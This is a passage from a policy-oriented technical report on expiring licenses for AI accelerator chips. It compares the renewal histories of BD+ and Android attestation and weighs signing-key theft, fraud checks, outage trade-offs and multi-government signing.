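| BD+, first version | October 2007 | March 19, 2008 | About five months |
| BD+, second version | 2008 | Soon afterward | Little |
| BD+, third version | About the end of November 2008 | Late December 2008 | About one month |

These dates support part of Kocher's argument. Macrovision could answer each break without replacing any players, which was impossible with DVDs. But the attackers got faster, probably because they understood the system better each time. A month of protection is worth something to a studio because it covers a film's first weeks on sale. The system would be worth much less if attackers eventually needed only a few days to break each update.

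Renewal also changed SlySoft's business. The company had typically charged €79 for its high-definition product, with free updates for life. It ended that offer on December 31, 2008, and switched to an annual subscription. BetaNews' *AnyDVD claims it defeats protection on latest BD+ discs* (2008) linked the change to the continuing work of breaking BD+. Supporters of expiring chip licenses hope to force this kind of repeated effort, but one company did the work for all its customers, who only had to install an update. One of Kocher's coauthors had told The Register (2004) that they would rather chase professional pirates than college students, but the professionals turned out to be the ones who could afford to keep up.

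### What a player needs and a chip does not

A Blu-ray player still needs a key for the next film even after its owner has removed every security check, and a pay-television box needs a new key every half second. Manufacturers could keep changing the protection because customers kept wanting new content. An AI chip with an expiring license needs only permission to run, so removing the license check is enough to keep it running.

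An issuer could put something the chip needs in each month's license, such as the key to an encrypted part of its firmware, so that deleting the license check would not be enough to keep the chip running. But an attacker who copied the decrypted firmware in January could still use it in February, whereas someone who decrypts January's film still does not have February's. To prevent this, the chip would have to store the decrypted firmware where the chip's holder could not read it, and erase it when the license expired. Petrie's security blocks avoid this problem because they stop a circuit from working and give the attacker nothing to copy.

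Delay hurts a chip's holder more than a film pirate. Suppose the defender changes the lock every 90 days and attackers need three weeks to break it again. Once they succeed, they can open every film released during those three weeks, so the pirates' customers have only had to wait. A chip that stands idle for the same three weeks permanently loses 23% of its working time in each 90-day cycle. If the defender changed the lock every 30 days, the loss would be 70%. This calculation applies only while the license check still works between breaks, and an attacker with other flaws in reserve would lose no time.

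Broadcasters and studios could also learn what to fix, because pirates sold their products openly. Pay-television operators bought pirate cards and took them apart, and the AACS group could examine SlySoft's program to find out which player had leaked its key. A government that unlocks AI chips for its own data centers has no reason to sell the method, so the issuer might keep changing its firmware for years without learning which flaw the attackers were using.

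## The license issuer as a target, and what renewal costs lawful users

A governed accelerator accepts any license signed with the issuer's key, so an attacker who steals that key, or tricks the issuer into signing a license, can run the chip without breaking its license check.

### What a stolen signing key opens

A thief who has the issuer's signing key can sign a license for any chip that holds the matching verification key. Petrie warns that this would completely bypass his off-switch. Thousands of security blocks don't help, because each one would find the forged license's signature valid.

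Someone who stole the signing key would still have to run a server to renew the chips' licenses on schedule. For 10,000 chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day, the server would sign about 230 answers a second, which an ordinary desktop computer can manage. As with the PlayStation 3's signing key, one leak would open every device that trusts the key, because anyone who had it could keep renewing the licenses as they expired.

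Petrie's 2025 design builds the verification key into the circuit. He preferred this to writing the key into antifuses after manufacture, when someone could write the wrong one by accident or on purpose. But nobody can change the key in a chip already sold. If a thief steals the issuer's signing key, the issuer can put a new verification key only in future chips. The old chips will accept the thief's licenses for as long as they work, even if smugglers obtain the chips years after the theft.

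In his 2024 design, the verification key is in the firmware, so the manufacturer can release a version with a new key. Lawful owners would have to install it by their next renewal, because the issuer would stop signing with the old key. Once rollback protection blocks the old firmware, licenses forged with the old key no longer work on those chips, even if someone later steals the chips. This is an advantage over a fixed key, but a chip holder who already has forged licenses does not need to update, and those licenses would make expired chips in a smuggler's warehouse work again.

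The firmware design also depends on the manufacturer's signing key. Petrie notes that an attacker could use the key to sign firmware without the license check, or could get an employee to add a backdoor. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 lists key revocation as a feature, so the company can presumably make those chips reject a leaked firmware key. If revocation requires an update, however, a smuggler will not install it.

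### Protecting a key that is always in use

Frequent renewal makes the signing key harder to protect. An issuer that signed one permanent license per chip could keep the key in a vault and take it out for a few hours a month. In Petrie's example of a million chips, the issuer signs 23,000 answers a second, so it needs the key in servers that run continuously and accept outside requests.

Petrie recommends hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key but never release it. A module makes the key very hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the servers around it can still send it signing requests. In the firmware design, the intruder could have future licenses signed in advance. Running 10,000 chips for five years would take about 2.7 million of Petrie's example licenses, which could be signed in 45 minutes at a thousand signatures a second. Nonces limit the damage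 because the intruder can get licenses only for nonces that chips have already generated, and those licenses run out soon after the issuer regains control.

Designers could make a stolen key expire too. The issuer would keep a master key offline and use it only to certify the working key that signs everyday licenses. Each certificate would cover a few numbered licenses for each chip, as in the limited license server for isolated data centers. A thief who copied the working key could then forge only the licenses covered by the latest certificate. The chip would have to keep a permanent count of its licenses. Petrie's main security block cannot do that, because it loses its memory without power, but his variant that writes an antifuse for each license could. A thief who stole the master key could still unlock chips permanently, though that key could stay in a vault between monthly signings.

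### Separate keys and several signers

Petrie also suggests a different key for each batch of chips. If a million chips came in 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them. Separate keys help much less if the issuer keeps all 100 in the same building.

They also conflict with fixing the key in the circuit. Manufacturers print a chip's circuits through patterned masks, so a new key requires changing at least one mask. Designers could instead put several keys in every chip and use fuses to select one, but this would bring back the configuration step that Petrie wanted to avoid.

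His blocks that use shared secret keys instead of public-key signatures create another target, because the issuer must keep a copy of every secret. A million chips with a thousand such blocks each would need a billion 256-bit keys, or 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Using several kinds of block reduces the danger if a different organization holds the secrets for each kind, since a thief would then have to steal from all of them.

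The issuer could also require several signatures on each license. In 2024 Petrie suggested that licenses might need signatures from multiple regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The next table compares the options for three signers, using invented probabilities. Each signer has a 5% chance of having its key stolen over the life of the chips and a 2% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign at any given time, independently of the other signers.

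| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can forge licenses | Chance that lawful users cannot renew |
|---|---|---|
| One signer only | 5% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 14% | Less than 0.001% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.01% | 6% |

Requiring signatures from two of three signers protects against both theft and outages better than relying on a single signer. Real signers would be less independent than this comparison assumes. Three regulators might buy the same security module, and one flaw could then expose all their keys. Allied governments might also refuse to sign at the same time. Even so, two of three looks like the best starting point for an issuer worried about both theft and outages.

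### Licenses obtained by deception

A smuggler who cannot steal the key can apply for licenses under a false name. Front companies are already common in the chip trade. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used them to get more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

A valid signature shows that the issuer approved a license for a particular chip or nonce, but not who has the chip, where it is or what it is doing. A front company in an approved country could pass messages between the issuer and chips somewhere else, and the issuer would see correct requests from a customer in good standing. At Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, a renewal for 10,000 chips would require sending about 100 megabytes, the size of a short video.

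Each renewal gives the issuer a chance to check what the signature cannot show.

| What the issuer wants to know | What it can check at renewal | How a smuggler might get past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chip | Company records, owners and sanctions lists | Use a front company with genuine papers |
| Where the chip is | How quickly the chip answers a nearby server | Extract the chip's secret key and answer from another machine |
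| Whether the chip is still in the approved building | The latest inspection | Move the chip after the inspectors leave |
| What the chip is doing | Declared activity, compared with samples of its memory | Do approved kinds of work for a hidden customer |

Location checks that time a chip's reply to a server are harder to defeat than critics cited by CSIS suggest. The critics argue that a state that controls its networks could use VPNs, proxies or artificial delays, and they are right about checks that rely on an internet address. But adding a delay to a timed reply can only make the chip seem farther from the server. A proxy near the server could reply sooner, but it could not sign the reply without the chip's secret key. The smuggler would have to extract that key, which might take delicate work on every chip.

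The checks would be cheap. CSIS estimates they would need less than $1 million of firmware work and 100 to 500 trusted servers, which would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A bigger difficulty is that a chip that doesn't reply may be legal, because some data centers have no outside connection and large operators rarely run all their chips at once. An issuer that required a timed reply at each renewal would not have to work out why a chip didn't reply, but it would need another procedure for unconnected sites.

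Inspections can cover those sites. Suppose an inspector picks 30 device IDs at random and asks to see the chips. If the owner has secretly moved 10% of all its chips, the inspector has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has moved only 1%, the chance is 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. The issuer can then stop renewing the licenses of the missing chips.

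A new license may be based on old information. If inspectors visit once a year, a smuggler who moves the chips the day after a visit can keep renewing a weekly license until the next visit. Shortening the license to a day would barely help, but inspecting twice a year would halve the time the smuggler can keep renewing.

The same problem affects checks on the holder. Frequent renewal helps expose fraud only if the issuer keeps collecting new evidence. If every renewal had an independent 2% chance of exposing a fraud, 35% of frauds would last a year with weekly renewals, compared with 78% with monthly ones. But a server that compares the same company name with the same sanctions list every week will find nothing new unless the list changes.

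Once the issuer does discover a fraud, it can stop the chips by refusing the next license, even if nobody knows where they are.

### How Android replaced keys that kept leaking

Android already uses renewal to deal with leaked keys. A bank may want to know that its app is running on a genuine phone whose owner hasn't altered the system software. The phone's secure hardware signs an attestation, and the bank's server checks that Google has certified the signing key.

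Phone makers used to install the attestation keys at the factory. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) explains that at least 100,000 phones shared each key, so that the key could not identify a single phone. But some makers failed to protect the keys. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes test tools that load keys from unencrypted files. If a maker uses such files in phones for sale, someone can copy the key and make a modified phone pass as genuine.

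Google could revoke a leaked key, but doing so also affected honest owners whose phones shared it. According to community reports cited by A-SIT Plus, Google often revoked a key within days to a couple of weeks after it became widely traded. Many black-market keys were therefore useless when buyers got them, or soon afterward. An attacker who kept a stolen key private could probably have used it for longer.

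*Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) announced a replacement. Each phone generates a permanent secret key inside its secure hardware, and the factory records only the matching public key. After the sale, the phone generates attestation keys and sends them to Google's servers in a request signed with its permanent key. The servers check the request and return certificates, and the phone has to request more when these expire. Bires wrote that the certificates usually last up to two months. By August 2026, phones were changing their keys every 14 days.

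If Google learns that an attacker has compromised a phone, it can refuse to renew the phone's certificates. It can also revoke one phone's keys without affecting others. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* states that leaks affect only the older, factory-installed keys. Google is assessing its own system, but the claim is plausible because factories no longer handle the secret keys.

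The change took years. Bires introduced the system as an option in Android 12 and expected to require it in Android 13. Google didn't drop factory-installed keys entirely until Android 16, and then only for phones that launch with that version, so older phones still have them.

Expiry works well here because the bank's server checks the certificate, and the owner of a modified phone cannmake that server accept an expired one. A smuggler, by contrast, has physical possession of the chip that checks the license. Android's method would be most useful for the key that a governed accelerator uses to report its firmware version or answer location checks. If someone extracted that key from one chip, the issuer could stop accepting it without cutting off a whole batch of chips.

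Short-lived certificates still depend on a root key, which Google must keep secret. A thief with that key could certify any number of fake phones. In 2026 Google moved to a new root key, which it described as a security improvement. Phones with the new system began receiving certificates under the new root in February and used only that root by April 10. Phones with factory-installed keys cannot switch, so banks have to keep accepting the old root as well.

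Even a planned change like this can shut out lawful users. Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, warned that any checking system without the new root would now reject most modern Android phones. Google had asked developers to add the new root by January, before the first phones switched. An issuer replacing a stolen chip-licensing key could not safely give that much notice. Chips with a fixed verification key, like the older phones, could not switch to a new one.

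### When lawful chips cannot renew

If the issuer stops signing licenses, because of a fault or an attack, every lawful chip eventually stops working. A larger allowance protects against this but also lets smuggled chips run longer. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, note a similar trade-off for licenses that force firmware updates, where shorter licenses bring updates sooner but burden the operator more.

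For example, suppose there are a million lawful chips and 10,000 smuggled ones, all with nearly full allowances. The issuer discovers the smuggled chips and refuses to renew their licenses. On another occasion, a cyberattack stops the issuer from signing anything for ten days.

| Allowance | Work by smuggled chips after the refusal | Work lost by lawful chips in the ten-day failure |
|---|---|---|
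| 1 day | 10,000 chip-days | 9 million chip-days |
| 7 days | 70,000 chip-days | 3 million chip-days |
| 14 days | 140,000 chip-days | None |
| 30 days | 300,000 chip-days | None |

Cutting the allowance from seven days to one prevents 60,000 chip-days of misuse but makes lawful users lose another 6 million chip-days. If the issuer caught a group of smugglers this large every year and had a ten-day failure once a decade, lawful users would lose ten chip-days for each one denied to smugglers. That could be worthwhile if the smuggled chips were training a dangerous model, but not if they were running ordinary chatbots. The allowance should probably be a little longer than the worst failure the issuer expects, since any time beyond that mostly helps smugglers.

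A power cut erases a chip's allowance, however large, in both of Petrie's designs. In the firmware design, the owner can then load a stored license and carry on, but chips with security blocks need new answers from the issuer. If a storm cut a data center's power for a minute and its network connection for three days, those chips could be idle for all three days.

Losing the signing key would be worse than an outage. If the verification key were fixed in the chip and nobody had a copy of the matching signing key, every chip would stop when its current allowance ran out and never run again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another target for theft. Designers could also give every chip a spare verification key and keep the matching signing key in a vault. The spare would keep the chips running if the main key were lost, but it wouldn't help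 if the main key were stolen, because the chips would still accept licenses signed with it. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace a lost key with an update.

The issuer might also close. *Regulation through "bricking"* (Tusikov, 2019) describes the case of the Revolv hub, which controlled lights, motion sensors and other household devices. Nest, a sister company of Google, bought Revolv in 2014 and ended the online service in 2016, so the hubs stopped working. Customers were offered refunds. If a government licensing office lost its funding or legal authority, far more expensive equipment could stop working. Legislators could require the office to leave permanent licenses with a court in case it closes, but those licenses would be very valuable to a thief.

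### Data centers with no outgoing connection

Some operators isolate their data centers from outside networks to protect military secrets or valuable AI models. Petrie and colleagues suggest bringing licenses into these data centers through a data diode, hardware that lets data through in only one direction, so that nothing can leave by the same route.

A data diode works for the firmware design, in which the owner reads the device IDs once and then only receives licenses, but not for Petrie's main security block, which needs an answer to a new nonce at every renewal. Those nonces have to leave the building, and the operator cannot properly check them for hidden data because encrypted secrets look just like random numbers.

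How much this matters depends on the size of the secret. If 10,000 sabotaged chips each sent 10 kilobytes of stolen data a day in place of real nonces, copying a one-terabyte AI model would take about 27 years. But a password or an encryption key would fit in a single renewal.

Petrie's variant without random numbers avoids this difficulty. Its nonces contain only an ID and a count, so an operator can check that the outgoing message contains nothing else. The issuer could also work out the next nonces itself and send licenses through a diode. It would then have to decide how many licenses to send in advance, knowing that the owner could keep using them after the issuer refused to send more.

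### Depending on another country's signature

Foreign buyers may object to expiring licenses even if the system never fails. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

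NVIDIA argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors should not have kill switches, noting that the processors are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. Many of these examples don't apply to the proposals for expiring licenses, which mostly concern data center AI chips. But the Chinese regulator's worry would apply fully to a chip with an expiring license, because the American government could stop the chip without a secret backdoor by openly declining to sign a license renewal.

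CSIS compares these objections to doubts about the American F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or dropped purchases, partly because of concerns that the United States could control the jet through its software. Rising costs also played a part, so the comparison is only modest evidence of how chip buyers would react. CSIS adds that China has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in its own chip companies. If licensing drives buyers to chips without a license check, the issuer will control fewer chips.

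Some customers have less choice. Petrie argues that a license requirement could let manufacturers sell to buyers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. If the alternative is a much slower chip, such a buyer might accept one that another government can stop, but would have good reason to ask for enough reserve licenses to outlast a political dispute.

Sharing control among governments might make licenses more acceptable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. No state could then shut down another's chips on its own, since all of them would have to refuse to sign. This might work for a treaty against terrorists or criminal groups, whom every member state wants to stop. It would not enforce American export controls if China could sign, because China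 could license any chip that reached it.

Requiring two of three signatures would prevent that, but two states could then cut off the third. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar danger with firmware that expires unless several governments approve an update. A government that had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. They propose requiring all the governments to approve new rules but only a majority to extend the old ones, so that no single government could force a shutdown.

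Governments would also need to know what the others had signed. One government might report chips as lost in transit, move them to a secret data center and license them without telling the others. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a governed processor that numbers everything it signs. This would make secret approvals harder, but they leave the details to further research.

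Aarne and Petrie also discuss a minimum level of computing that no government could take away. Chips in a small enough cluster, with slow enough connections to other machines, would keep running without current approval. A hospital or university with a few chips could then keep working through an outage or a diplomatic dispute, while a large training run would still need approval. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.
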